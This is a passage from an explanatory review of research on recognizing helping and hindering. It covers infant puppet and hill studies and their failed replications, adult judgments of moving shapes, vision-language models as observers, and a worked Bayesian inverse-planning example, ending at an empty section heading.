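# Can machine learning models recognize helping and hindering from observed behavior?

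## What are helping and hindering, and what does recognizing them require?

Whether an action helps or hinders another agent depends on what that agent is trying to do. For example, one figure on a hillside pushes another toward the top. The push helps if the second figure wants to reach the summit and hinders if it wants to get down into the valley, even though the force and direction are the same in both cases.

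Psychologists have long used small scenes of helping and hindering to study how people understand one another. *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* describes one shown to infants, in which a climber puppet tries and fails to get up a steep hill while one puppet bumps it upward and another bumps it down. Machine learning researchers have since used similar scenes to find out whether a model that can name the objects and movements in a video can also tell if one agent is helping or hindering another.

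In the hill scene, the pusher is the actor and the climber is the recipient. Helping means acting in order to make the recipient more likely to reach its goal, and hindering means acting in order to make that less likely. These definitions are close to those in *Help or Hinder*, a 2009 paper by Ullman, Baker and colleagues on how people infer social goals. In that paper, a helper acts to maximize the other agent's probability of realizing its goals, and a hinderer acts to minimize it. Both definitions depend on the recipient's goal and the actor's intention, which a camera cannot record.

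*Social evaluation of intentional, truly accidental, and negligently accidental helpers and harmers* (Woo, Steckler and colleagues, 2017) uses a puppet show that varies what one puppet wants and what another knows and intends, while keeping the visible event almost constant. A toy moose sits on a tall clear shelf, the shelf goes over, and the moose ends up near the floor. In some versions a tiger puppet has just jumped for the moose three times and given up, so the fall puts the toy within reach. In others the tiger has worked to get the moose onto the shelf, and the fall undoes its work. Sometimes a dog puppet watches the tiger's attempts, walks over and pushes the shelf. Sometimes the dog is off stage during the attempts and knocks the shelf over on its way to a rubber duck. When the tiger wants the moose down, it can get the toy after either fall, but only the dog that saw the attempts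 and pushed on purpose was helping.

Definitions of helping differ. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, define mature helping by utility, meaning rewards minus costs. On this view, the helper aims to lower the costs of the recipient's action or make its result more rewarding. This covers cases that a definition based on probability handles badly. Holding a door for someone with a free hand hardly changes whether that person gets through, yet most people would call it help. Children seem to share this broader idea by preschool age. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) report that preschoolers identify the agent who reduced the other's costs as the helper. In many test scenes the two definitions differ little, because the recipient is failing or short of time and anything that saves it effort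 also improves its chances.

### Effect, intention, motive and evaluation

People often conflate several things when they call an act helpful. The effect is how the act changed the recipient's chances of success, and the intention is how the actor meant to change those chances. The motive is why the actor wanted that change. The evaluation is the observer's response to the actor, such as liking, praise or blame.

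In ordinary life, someone can intend to help without helping, or help without intending to. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, give the example of a young child who means to help with the grocery shopping but slows it down. This is failed help. The dog on its way to the duck is the opposite case, accidental help. To judge the effect, an observer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the actor, and the film doesn't show that second course of events either.

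Wu and colleagues tested whether people keep these judgments separate. In their animations, a red figure has limited time to reach a star, and a blue figure can move boxes that red cannot. Four groups of 50 people watched the same 30 scenes. One group rated whether blue meant to help or hinder, another whether red would have succeeded without blue, a third how much effort blue made, and the last how responsible blue was for the outcome. In two scenes where red reached the star, people rated blue's intention and effort about the same, but they held blue more responsible in the scene where red could not have succeeded alone. In another scene, blue blocked red's way, but red would have run out of time anyway, so blue's intention to hinder did not affect the outcome.

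Both judgments contributed to responsibility ratings. Intention ratings alone predicted the average responsibility ratings with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for ratings of what would have happened without blue and 0.93 for the two together. In a further experiment, where the figures could anticipate and deceive each other, the difference blue made predicted responsibility slightly better than its intention did (0.86 against 0.83). So it would be a mistake to treat either one as the real meaning of "help". The choice of definition also matters for scoring a test. If helping is defined by intention, the child in the supermarket helped, while Wu and colleagues would say that the child intended to help but did not. A model could reasonably give either answer, depending on how it interpreted the question.

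Hindering also differs from harming, because an agent can hinder someone without injuring them. Wu and colleagues reserve "hindering" for obstructing someone's progress and "harming" for causing damage or injury, whereas Woo and colleagues call the puppet that ruins the tiger's work a harmer.

A motive is the reason behind an intention. A woman may push the climber up the hill because she is fond of it, or because it owes her money and can repay her once it reaches the top. She intends the same thing in both cases, but her motive can change what people think of her. *How inferred motives shape moral judgements* (Carlson, Bigman and colleagues, 2022), a review of the research, reports that the possibility of self-interest can make people think less of a helpful act, while acting on a moral principle can excuse someone who did harm.

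That change happens in the evaluation, which is a different operation from recognition. Recognition is telling help from hindrance, whether or not the observer prefers one. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues treat the two operations as functionally distinct and think that different mechanisms probably support them. An observer can see that a lookout who warns a burglar about the police is helping the burglar, and still condemn it. Evaluation also draws on facts that recognition does not need. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, list among them the recipient's consent, its capacity for suffering and whether it seems to deserve what it gets. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, ties moral judgment to the violation of a norm, but plenty of hindering violates none, such as a goalkeeper blocking a striker's shots.

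The hardest everyday case to classify is a parent who grabs a child about to run into a road after a ball. The parent deliberately blocks the child's goal of getting the ball, which is hindering by the definitions above. But the parent does it to keep the child safe, and almost anyone watching would approve. Philosophers call this paternalism, which Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's welfare, interests or values. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues classify a similar case as helping, in which a mother puts a scarf and hat on a resisting child who wants to get out into the snow.

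The disagreement is over how broadly to define "goal". If it includes everything that is good for the recipient, the parent at the roadside is helping. But then any interference can pass for help, as long as the actor has a theory about what is good for the recipient. It is clearer to define the goal as what the recipient is trying to do and to record welfare separately. Whether the interference was right is a separate question, and *Paternalism towards children* finds no blanket justification for it even with children, though many particular instances are justified.

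Young children make trade-offs of this sort. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, five-year-olds who were asked for chocolate gave fruit snacks instead if the chocolate would make the recipient sick. When the alternative was carrots, they did not override the request. *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping* starts from the idea that a request can also differ from the goal behind it. Someone who asks for a pen that has run dry wants to write, and a helper can serve that goal by bringing a different pen from the one requested.

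### Heider and Simmel's film

Many of the scenes in this literature use plain moving shapes, following a film about two and a half minutes long that Heider and Simmel (1944) describe in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They complained that earlier studies of how people perceive others had shown faces without situations, so they left out faces and showed a situation instead. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate, and moved them a little between exposures. The only other object was a rectangle with a section that opened like a door.

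While the two triangles fight in the film, the disc goes into the "house". The large triangle follows it in, shuts the door and chases it around. Then the small triangle moves along the outside wall and opens the door, the disc comes out, and they shut the large triangle inside. Most people would say the small triangle helped the disc escape. Shutting the large triangle inside also hindered it, so a single episode can involve helping one agent and hindering another.

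Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. The exception wrote about solids and rectangles, though she once called the large triangle "he". Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons and asked them ten questions. In this group, 35 described the large triangle in words such as "aggressive" or "bully", 33 thought the disc had gone into the house for protection or out of fear, and five called the small triangle protective, loyal or devoted.

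A third group of 44 watched the film backward. All but two still saw the actions of persons, but their stories varied widely. One viewer saw a prisoner and his executioner, another a couple quarreling over their child. The shapes followed the same paths in reverse, but a blow from the large triangle now looked like a blow from the small one. Even in the forward film, a disc that enters a house might be hiding, looking for something, or being forced inside. "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves," Heider and Simmel wrote; viewers inferred it from what the other shapes did and from what came before and after.

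The method lasted because it removes faces, voices and posture, leaving a stimulus that experimenters can define exactly and vary at will. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* presents a modern remake with 32 new animations. It reports that the 1944 work has more than 3,000 citations and that many researchers still use the original film.

Heider and Simmel's animation has a drawback as a test because it has no right answers. They said they were not studying whether viewers were correct, and none of their ten questions asks about help. Later animations have the same problem. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, Yun and Lu (2025) showed 114 students 27 clips of two triangles. Someone had made each clip by acting out a verb such as "hug", "lead" or "bother", and the students chose from the 27 verbs. Most clips drew several different labels.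 One solution is to program the agents, as Wu and colleagues did with the blue figure, so that the experimenter knows the actor's goal.

### What an observer has to work out

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues take apart a scene that looks trivial. A lion puppet struggles with the lid of a box that has a toy inside, a dog puppet comes and opens the box, and the lion takes the toy. To see help here, an observer has to do at least the following:

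1. Track the agents. The observer must keep the lion and the dog apart and know which things move by themselves. Heider and Simmel's viewers always saw the shapes moving the door, never the door moving the shapes, because the door never moved alone.
2. Infer the recipient's goal. The lion wants the toy, and the lid is only in the way. Since the lion fails at first, the observer has to infer an outcome that has not happened yet.
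3. Judge what the act did to that goal. This takes the comparison with a world in which the dog stayed away.
4. Infer the actor's intention. The dog may have wanted the box open for reasons of its own. Someone who takes the cap off a bottle that another person is holding might be helping, or might want the cap, and an observer may need a word of thanks, or the knowledge that caps are worthless, to decide.

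An error at the second step can reverse the answer, as in the hill example, and an error at the fourth means mistaking an accident for help. The steps don't have to happen in this order. The model of Ullman and colleagues infers both agents' goals together by inverse planning, which means working out which goals would have led roughly rational agents to act as they did.

The second and fourth steps require theory of mind, the capacity to infer goals, beliefs and other mental states from behavior. It is unsettled whether an observer always needs it. Ullman and colleagues describe a shortcut for the hill, which is to call the push help if it moves the climber in the direction the climber was last moving on its own. That rule uses only what is on the screen, and it works for the hill. But helping can take many forms. In their maze, a large agent could help a small one by pushing it toward its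 target, clearing a boulder out of its path, or just moving aside. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues contrast helping with chasing and giving, which do have a characteristic form. A rule about pushes can't identify help that consists of moving aside, so good performance on one kind of scene is weak evidence of the general ability.

The machine observers discussed here are mostly vision-language models, which take text along with images or video frames and answer in text. Models that take video are usually called video-language models. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes one built to recognize intentions. It takes a video and a written question about what an agent in the video intends, and it returns a written description of the intention.

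A model of this kind often receives less of the video than a person does. Yun and Lu gave their triangle clips to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could take at most 50 images at once, and asked it to pick a label and describe the animation. The clips ran at 50 frames a second, so the researchers provided only every fifth or every fifteenth frame, which reduces a four-second clip to 40 or about 13 still images. At the sparser rate, the images are 0.3 seconds apart, and a short push can begin and end between two of them. The model then has to work out who moved whom from the positions before and after.

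The text prompt can reveal part of the answer. For example, "Is the blue figure helping or hindering the red one?" identifies the actor and the recipient and allows only two answers. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues raise the same caution about studies of adults, who in one experiment rated how much an event looked like "helping" and in another chose from a short list of goals that included "help". Heider and Simmel's first instruction, to write down what happened, gave viewers no such hint.

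## What do infants understand about helpers and hinderers?

Infants cannot tell anyone whether a puppet was helping, so psychologists work from what infants reach for and where they look. If an infant sees two characters side by side and reaches for one, or looks at it for longer, researchers take this as a preference. They also use looking time in a quite different way. In the violation-of-expectation method, the infant sees one event at a time, and a longer look counts as a sign of surprise. (When researchers give models similar tasks, prediction error takes the place of looking time.)

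A preference is a kind of evaluation, while surprise can show what an infant has recognized even if the infant likes neither character. Most of the debate about infants and helpers concerns preferences, and the original finding has not held up well. The evidence from surprise is newer and there is less of it, but it bears more directly on recognition.

### The hill experiment

The original finding comes from Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), who tested infants of six and ten months in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*. Their climber was usually a red wooden disc with large plastic eyes, which the experimenters fixed so that it always gazed uphill. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, describes the show step by step:

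1. The climber goes easily up a shallow slope to a landing and wiggles there.
2. It tries the steeper slope above, gets a third of the way and comes back down. It tries again and gets two thirds of the way. It slows as it rises and speeds up as it falls, as if it were struggling against gravity.
3. On the third try another character comes in. The helper enters from below and bumps the climber twice, up to the top, where the climber bounces for several seconds. The hinderer enters from above and bumps the climber down twice, and the climber rolls end over end to the bottom.

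Infants watched one character help and another hinder, in alternation, until they habituated, meaning that their attention had fallen below a preset level. When they could then reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. The helper was a blue square for some infants and a yellow triangle for others, so a preference for one shape or color could not explain the result. Other infants chose between one of these characters and a neutral one. They preferred the helper to the neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

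Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom also tested whether infants simply like whatever pushes things upward. They showed new groups an eyeless red disc that never moved by itself, with one character pushing it up the hill and another pushing it down. Infants of this age take self-propelled movement as a sign of agency, so this disc should not seem to want anything, and pushing it uphill should not seem like help. The infants chose the two pushers equally often, which rules out a simple liking for upward pushes. But unlike the climber, the disc also did not struggle on the slope or bounce at the top.

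Hamlin and Wynn (2011) added two scenes in *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*. In the ball scene, a puppet drops its ball, and one character gives it back while another takes it away. In the box scene, one character helps a puppet open a box that holds a toy, and another slams the lid shut. Five-month-olds reached for the character that returned the ball, and three-month-olds, who are too young to reach reliably, looked longer at that character.

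### Goals or bouncing?

In the hill show, the climber bounced only after the helper had pushed it. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) argued in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* that this was enough to explain infants' choices, without any understanding of goals. On their account, infants enjoy the bounce and dislike the collisions, and they carry these feelings over to whichever character was there.

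In the first experiment, the climber did not bounce, and eight ten-month-olds chose between the helper and a neutral character that had walked past the climber. Seven chose the neutral character, which had not collided with anyone. The next experiment varied where the climber bounced. When it bounced at the top after being helped, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom after the hinderer had knocked it down, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight infants chose each character.

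These groups are small. A result of 12 or more out of 16 occurs by chance about 4% of the time counting only the predicted direction, as Scarf and colleagues did, and about 8% counting both directions. Still, the helper pushed the climber uphill in all three groups, so under the social account infants should have preferred it each time.

Scarf and colleagues applied the same idea to an earlier result with three-month-olds. The infants had looked at the helper for 13.1 seconds and the hinderer for 6.2. They also looked much longer at a neutral character than at the hinderer (12.3 seconds against 2.9), but looked at the helper and a neutral character for about the same time (8.6 and 8.2 seconds). Hamlin's group took this to mean that young infants give more weight to bad behavior than to good. Scarf's group thought instead that three-month-olds might enjoy bouncing less than older infants do.

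Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the two sets of shows differed in more than the bounce. In the Scarf version the climber's loose pupils dropped on the slope, so it looked downhill for much of the time. It also moved at the same fast speed in both directions, kept rising between the helper's bumps as though it could manage alone, and started down before the hinderer touched it. An infant watching this show might not realize that the climber wanted to reach the top. The infant would then not see either push as help or hindrance, and might well choose based on the bounce instead.

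Hamlin tested this in 2015 with infants 6 to 11 months old. Two groups saw the films that each team had published. Two more groups saw new films that separated gaze from bouncing. In one, the climber looked uphill and never bounced. In the other, its eyes were loose and it bounced after the helper's push.

| Study and show | Climber's eyes | Bounce | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
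| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After helping | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After hindering | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, 2007 films | Fixed uphill | After helping | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, Scarf films | Loose | After helping | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, new films | Fixed uphill | Never | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new films | Loose | After helping | 12 of 25 |

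In Hamlin's laboratory, infants preferred the helper when the climber's eyes were fixed, even without a bounce. A bounce did not produce the preference when the eyes were loose, although the climber still slowed and sped up as if struggling. Infants therefore seem to have learned more about the climber's goal from its gaze than from its movement.

This fits the idea that infants first work out what the climber wants and then judge the pushers by whether they help or hinder that goal. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) provides further support. In four experiments, infants and toddlers evaluated two helpers differently, in line with their developing understanding of how one action can serve a further goal.

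The reply has weak points, though. The two new films differ in both gaze and bounce, so they show which cue influences infants' choices more but do not isolate the effect of either. The helper in the Scarf films was always a red triangle, so color or shape could also have affected those choices. And when the climber bounced at the top, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper in Scarf's live show, but only 9 of 24 did after watching films of it in Hamlin's laboratory. This counts against the bouncing account, but it also shows how much these choices can vary when infants see much the same events.

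### Failed replications

Other laboratories had trouble replicating the preference for helpers. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova et al., 2015) reports two attempts to replicate the box scene study, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. A different team of experimenters ran each attempt. The first team followed the published methods as closely as it could and the second changed them slightly, but neither found a reliable preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) tested the hill scene again, using animated films and Hamlin's advice on the procedure. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

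A few failures of this size would not be surprising even if the preference were real. *Infants' evaluation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018), a meta-analysis of the available studies, found that 68% of infants chose the prosocial character. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, lowered the figure to 64%, far below the 93% (26 of 28 infants) in the first hill experiment. If the true figure is 64%, a study of 32 infants would find a statistically significant preference only about a quarter of the time.

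In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tried to settle the matter by testing many more infants. The 37 laboratories in their project, ManyBabies 4, ran the same hill experiment with the same films. They tested 1,018 infants between about five and ten months old and kept 567 in the analysis. Of the infants who saw a climber with a goal, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who saw the characters push an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. With roughly 300 infants in the climber condition, a true preference of 64% for the helper would almost certainly have shown up.

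Losing 44% of the infants is not far out of line for this kind of work. Hamlin excluded 30 of 78 infants (38%) in one experiment and 23 of 73 (32%) in the other, mostly because of fussiness, mistakes in the procedure or a failure to choose. The infants who never habituated might not have taken in the show, but *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) reports no main effect of habituation status, although the statistics only slightly favor no effect over a real one. The correction leaves the study's conclusions unchanged.

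Hamlin, whose earlier claim ManyBabies 4 tested, was also its senior author. Reactions to the study have been cautious. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* points out that filming the shows ensures every infant sees the same performance but may change how infants engage with the characters. It quotes Michael Frank, who founded the ManyBabies consortium and accepts that the original finding may have been wrong, as warning that "we shouldn’t be so quick to jump to conclusions".

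Film alone is a poor explanation, because the infants in Hamlin's 2015 study also watched films and 20 of 24 chose the helper. Perhaps the preference develops later than the first studies suggested, but a new finding with newborns points the other way. The notes to a podcast interview with Hamlin, It's Innate's *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), describe a paper in which five-day-olds preferred helping events to hindering events. If that result holds up, a preference for helping starts early, though the newborns preferred to watch a kind of event, while the hill experiment measured which character infants chose.

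The hill may just be a poor scene for this purpose. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used the ball scene instead and tested infants at home over Zoom. A bear jumps about with a ball and loses it to one of two rabbits. The bear opens its arms to ask for the ball back, and on the third request the rabbit either rolls the ball over or runs off with it. After four helpful acts by one rabbit and four unhelpful acts by the other, the infants saw both rabbits on the screen for 30 seconds. They looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

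That is a strong result for such a small sample, but the scene and measure differed from those in ManyBabies 4 and the infants were slightly older, so it does not overturn that larger study. It also does not resolve Scarf's concern, because the bear ends up with its ball in one event and without it in the other, and infants might simply prefer the first ending.

### A helper who hinders once

In their second experiment, Woo and colleagues tested how infants judge a rabbit that changes its behavior. One rabbit acted the same way five times. The other did the opposite four times, then acted like the first on its last turn. If infants keep something like a running average, they should still prefer the rabbit that helped more often.

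The 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, 12.0 seconds against 9.6, and the difference was significant in the researchers' planned analysis. But that rabbit's share of the looking was only 54%, which was not reliably above half, and only 27 of the 48 infants looked at it more. In a third experiment, the odd act came first and the preference disappeared, with 35 of 69 infants looking more at the rabbit that was more helpful overall.

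Infants may give extra weight to what they see first, as adults do, but the weak result in the second experiment is little evidence for this. They may also have lost track of a rabbit that both helped and hindered. Older children find inconsistency hard too. Woo and colleagues cite work by Yucel and colleagues in which four-year-olds did not distinguish consistent characters from ones who were sometimes kind and sometimes unkind.

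The second experiment provides no good evidence that infants noticed a helper turning into a hinderer. When the inconsistent rabbit switched, infants looked about a second and a half longer than on the trial before. Their looking time changed by only 0.2 seconds for the consistent rabbit, but the difference between the two rabbits was not statistically significant. The researchers had not chosen the sample size with this measure in mind, and four earlier acts may have been too few for infants to form a firm expectation.

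### What infants expect a helper to do next

An observer has a practical reason to keep track of helpers. According to *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents in infants, children, and adults*, someone who has helped another person will probably be helpful in the future. If infants expect this, they should be surprised when a hinderer starts helping.

Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, ran four experiments on this question, each with 52 infants aged 14 or 15 months. In the first, a yellow ball-shaped character struggles to push a boulder up a hill. One character helps it push, and another shoves it and the boulder back down. Infants see each event three times. In a new scene, the yellow character shows that it wants to get to a platform, but a large wall blocks the path. Either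 the earlier helper or hinderer then moves the wall away.

Infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer moved the wall and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did. The effect was moderate (d = 0.45, a little under half a standard deviation) and in the direction expected if the hinderer's action surprised them more.

The change of scene makes this good evidence of recognition. On the hill, the helper pushed the yellow character in the direction it was trying to go. At the wall, the helper did not touch the yellow character and moved at right angles to its path. Both acts helped the yellow character toward its goal. An observer who relied on the shortcut from the hill, calling a push helpful if it continued the recipient's own motion, could not have used it to identify the helper at the wall.

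Pepe and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Duh and colleagues found that infants who had grown bored with an actor looked longer again when the actor switched from helping to hindering or the reverse. When Taborda-Osorio and colleagues showed infants what looked like a single character that sometimes helped and sometimes hindered, the infants concluded that there were two characters behind the screen.

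The second experiment with the wall replaced the yellow character with a lavender cone that infants had not seen before. Infants looked about equally long whether the helper or the hinderer moved the wall (19.6 and 19.4 seconds, respectively). The difference in results between the first two experiments was statistically reliable. Infants therefore seem to have learned that one character favored the yellow character, not that it was kind in general.

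This conclusion conflicts with other studies, in which infants and toddlers between 14 and 30 months watched someone hinder another person and then share things out among new recipients. Infants normally expect equal shares, but they did not expect them from a hinderer. Some researchers concluded that infants see hinderers as bad in general. Pepe and colleagues note that the infants did not expect unequal shares either. They suggest that infants may think of whoever shares things out as a leader or caregiver, and may doubt that a hinderer fills that role.

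In the third experiment, the helper could help either its old partner or a new character, each blocked by a wall. Infants were not surprised when it helped the new character instead of its old partner. They looked for 18.0 seconds in that case and 18.3 seconds when it helped the old partner. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants had seen the helper be good to one character but did not know how it felt about the other, so either choice was informative. They proposed this explanation alongside the null result, so it needed a separate test.

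In the fourth experiment, a helper on a plateau could push a ball down to one of three characters, A, B or C. Infants saw it help A when A was alone, choose B over A, and choose C over B, each three times. Then A and C appeared together for the first time. Infants looked longer when the helper chose A than when it chose C (8.7 seconds versus 7.4, d = 0.37), as if they had expected it to choose C.

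The researchers conclude that infants rank recipients by how much the helper cares about them. However, the helper had helped A and C equally often, but had passed over A three times and never passed over C. An infant who remembered only this would also expect the helper to choose C. Either way, infants tracked whom the helper favored, even while the characters on the screen kept changing. That makes it less likely that the new character in the second experiment had merely confused them.

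### When infants show no preference

If infants prefer helpers, and controls rule out bouncing and pleasant endings as the reason, then infants must be able to tell helpers from hinderers. The absence of a preference does not show that they cannot. An infant may recognize who helped and not care, or may care but still reach for the other character because of its color. Each infant in a reaching study usually makes only one choice, so even a minor influence can hide a preference.

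ManyBabies 4 and the smaller failed replications are therefore evidence about evaluation. They make it doubtful that infants reach for helpers in the hill scene, but they do not show what the infants understood about it. Pepe and colleagues make this argument for infants in their second year. The infants they tested formed clear expectations about which character would help again, at the same age when Schlingloff's infants split evenly between helper and hinderer. The null result with the lavender cone concerns what infants conclude about an actor's motives. It is not evidence against recognition either, because the first experiment had already shown that infants could tell the two actors apart.

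Recording brain activity is another way to look for recognition without asking infants to choose. Cowell and Decety (2015) used EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, with 73 children between 12 and 24 months. Brain responses differed between prosocial and antisocial characters, but the children as a group showed no significant preference for helpers after the hill scene. *The neuropsychology of infants' pro-social preferences* (Gredebäck, Kaduk and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of six-month-olds. One brain response, which comes roughly 400 milliseconds after a picture appears, differed between helpers and hinderers, but not between characters that had made the same movements without helping or hindering anyone.

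A difference in brain response shows that infants distinguish the characters, but it cannot show that they think of one as helping. Pepe's wall experiment comes closer to showing this, because infants had to connect two acts that looked nothing alike. But its infants were at least 14 months old, several months older than any in ManyBabies 4. For younger infants, the main evidence of recognition is still Hamlin's finding that their choices vary with the climber's gaze, and that finding depends on a preference that 37 laboratories together could not reproduce.

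## How do adults infer help, and can the inference be written as a calculation?

Adults can say what they see in a scene, so researchers don't have to infer it from where they look. Their answers can also be used to test any theory of how people recognize help. A good theory should yield a confident judgment for scenes that people are confident about and an uncertain one for scenes that divide them.

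### What adults see in moving shapes

People agree well about some kinds of interaction. Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, had pairs of people in Berlin steer two arrowheads around an empty screen while chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting or playing. The players earned money whenever a third person, watching from another room, named the right category. Twelve other German adults then watched some of the recordings and picked the right category 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

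The researchers gave a simpler test, with two choices per clip, to 23 adults from the Shuar, a people who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon. These adults had almost no experience with computers, but they were right 79% of the time, compared with 80% for 40 German adults and 50% for guessing. The most common mistake in both groups was choosing "playing" when the clip showed something else.

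These scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary movement, because the researchers kept only the 24 of 240 recordings that earlier viewers had found easiest to classify. Helping was not one of the categories, and because helping has no characteristic form, agreement about chasing is weak evidence that people would agree about helping.

With more categories to choose from, people agree less, as Yun and Lu found when students had to choose among 27 verbs for each clip of two triangles. Their second study asked how people organize these interactions in their minds. Seventy students watched three clips at a time and picked the odd one out, which showed how similar they found each pair of clips. The researchers then tried to predict the similarities in several ways:

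| What the prediction used | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|
| The verb that the animator had acted out | 0.14 |
| Speed, acceleration, distance and other visual features | 0.34 |
| Full descriptions of the clips by other people | 0.35 |
| Only the verbs in those descriptions | 0.41 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.81 |

The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach, given how much people disagree. Predictions based on the verbs in viewers' descriptions came closest to it, but not very close. Visual features still explained part of the judgments after the researchers controlled for all the language-based predictions, so people seem to use both the movement and what they take it to mean.

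*Neural Representations of Social Interactivity*, by Torabian, Pyles and colleagues, reports brain scans of 30 people watching 100 animations of two triangles and a circle. In parts of the right temporal lobe and nearby cortex that respond to social scenes, the distance between the shapes was one of the best predictors of activity. People's free descriptions also predicted it, but a list of interaction words that included "help", "cooperation" and "argue" predicted it less well. The researchers suggest that parts of this region may register cues that agents are interacting, rather than the kind of interaction.

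Some of the disagreement between viewers comes from lasting differences between them. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) told people that two moving dots were children in a park and varied how fast the dots charged at each other. People rated each clip on a scale from playing to fighting. Each person had a characteristic pattern of ratings that persisted when they were retested about a month later. Varrier and colleagues therefore criticize studies that score viewers against a label chosen by the experimenter, giving "helping versus hindering" as one example.

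The criticism is fair for hand-made animations. If the shapes are programmed, we know what each one was trying to do, but their movement may still fit several explanations, and a viewer who chooses the wrong one may have reasoned well. A better question is how probable each explanation is, given what the viewer saw.

### Inverse planning

In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) proposed that people infer goals by running planning backward, from the actions they see to the goals that would have made those actions worth taking. Ullman and colleagues extended this idea to helping by letting one agent's reward depend on another's.

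The calculation starts with the actor's utility, which is how good an act is from the actor's point of view:

utility = own reward + α × recipient's reward − cost

The social weight α is positive for a helper, negative for a hinderer and zero for someone indifferent to the recipient. Ullman and colleagues write it as ρ and use a simpler version of the formula. Their actor wants either to reach an object or to affect the other agent, so its own reward and its social reward are competing explanations of its behavior and are never added together.

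The next formula says how the actor chooses. It usually takes the act with the highest utility but sometimes takes a worse one:

P(act | α) = exp(β × utility of the act) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all available acts

The number β measures how consistently the actor picks the best option. When β is zero, the actor chooses at random, and when it is very high, the actor almost always picks the best option.

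Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the act given α into the probability of α given the act:

P(α | act) = P(act | α) × P(α) ÷ P(act)

Here P(α) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought each value of α was before seeing anything. If the observer doesn't know the recipient's goal, it does the calculation for every combination of α and goal, then adds up the results for each α.

### A worked example

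Suppose a climber on a hill wants to reach the top. Another agent, the actor, can push it up, push it down or do nothing, and these outcomes are worth +1, −1 and 0 to the climber. The actor's own reward is −0.5 for pushing in either direction and 0 for doing nothing. Let β be 2, and let α be +1, 0 or −1, all equally likely at first.

For a helper, pushing up has a utility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, pushing down has −1.5 and doing nothing has 0. Multiplying these utilities by β and taking exponentials gives 2.72, 0.05 and 1, which add up to 3.77. A helper therefore pushes up with probability 2.72 ÷ 3.77, or 0.72. The table shows the utility of each act, with its probability in parentheses.

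| Actor | Push up | Push down | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper (α = +1) | 0.5 (0.72) | −1.5 (0.01) | 0 (0.27) |
| Indifferent (α = 0) | −0.5 (0.21) | −0.5 (0.21) | 0 (0.58) |
| Hinderer (α = −1) | −1.5 (0.01) | 0.5 (0.72) | 0 (0.27) |

Now the observer sees one push up. Because the priors are equal, it can divide each number in the "push up" column by the column's total. This gives a probability of 0.76 for help, 0.22 for indifference and 0.01 for hindrance. A second push up raises help to 0.92, because an indifferent actor is unlikely to make that effort twice. If the actor had done nothing, indifference would have been the best guess at 0.52, with help and hindrance at 0.24 each.

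The effort of pushing also affects the result. If pushing took no effort, the probability of help after a single push up would be only 0.71, since an indifferent actor might push for no particular reason. If the effort were set at 1 instead of 0.5, the probability would be 0.81.

The result changes if the observer doesn't know what the climber wants. If the climber is equally likely to want the top or the bottom, with the payoffs reversed, the probabilities after one push up are 0.39 for help, 0.39 for hindrance and 0.22 for indifference. After a second push, they are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. More pushes make it clearer that the actor cares what happens to the climber, but they can never show whether the actor is helping or hindering. For that, the observer needs evidence about what the climber wants, such as its earlier attempts or the direction of its gaze. Even with a 90% chance that the climber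 wants the top, the probability of help after one push is only 0.69.

### How well the calculation fits adults

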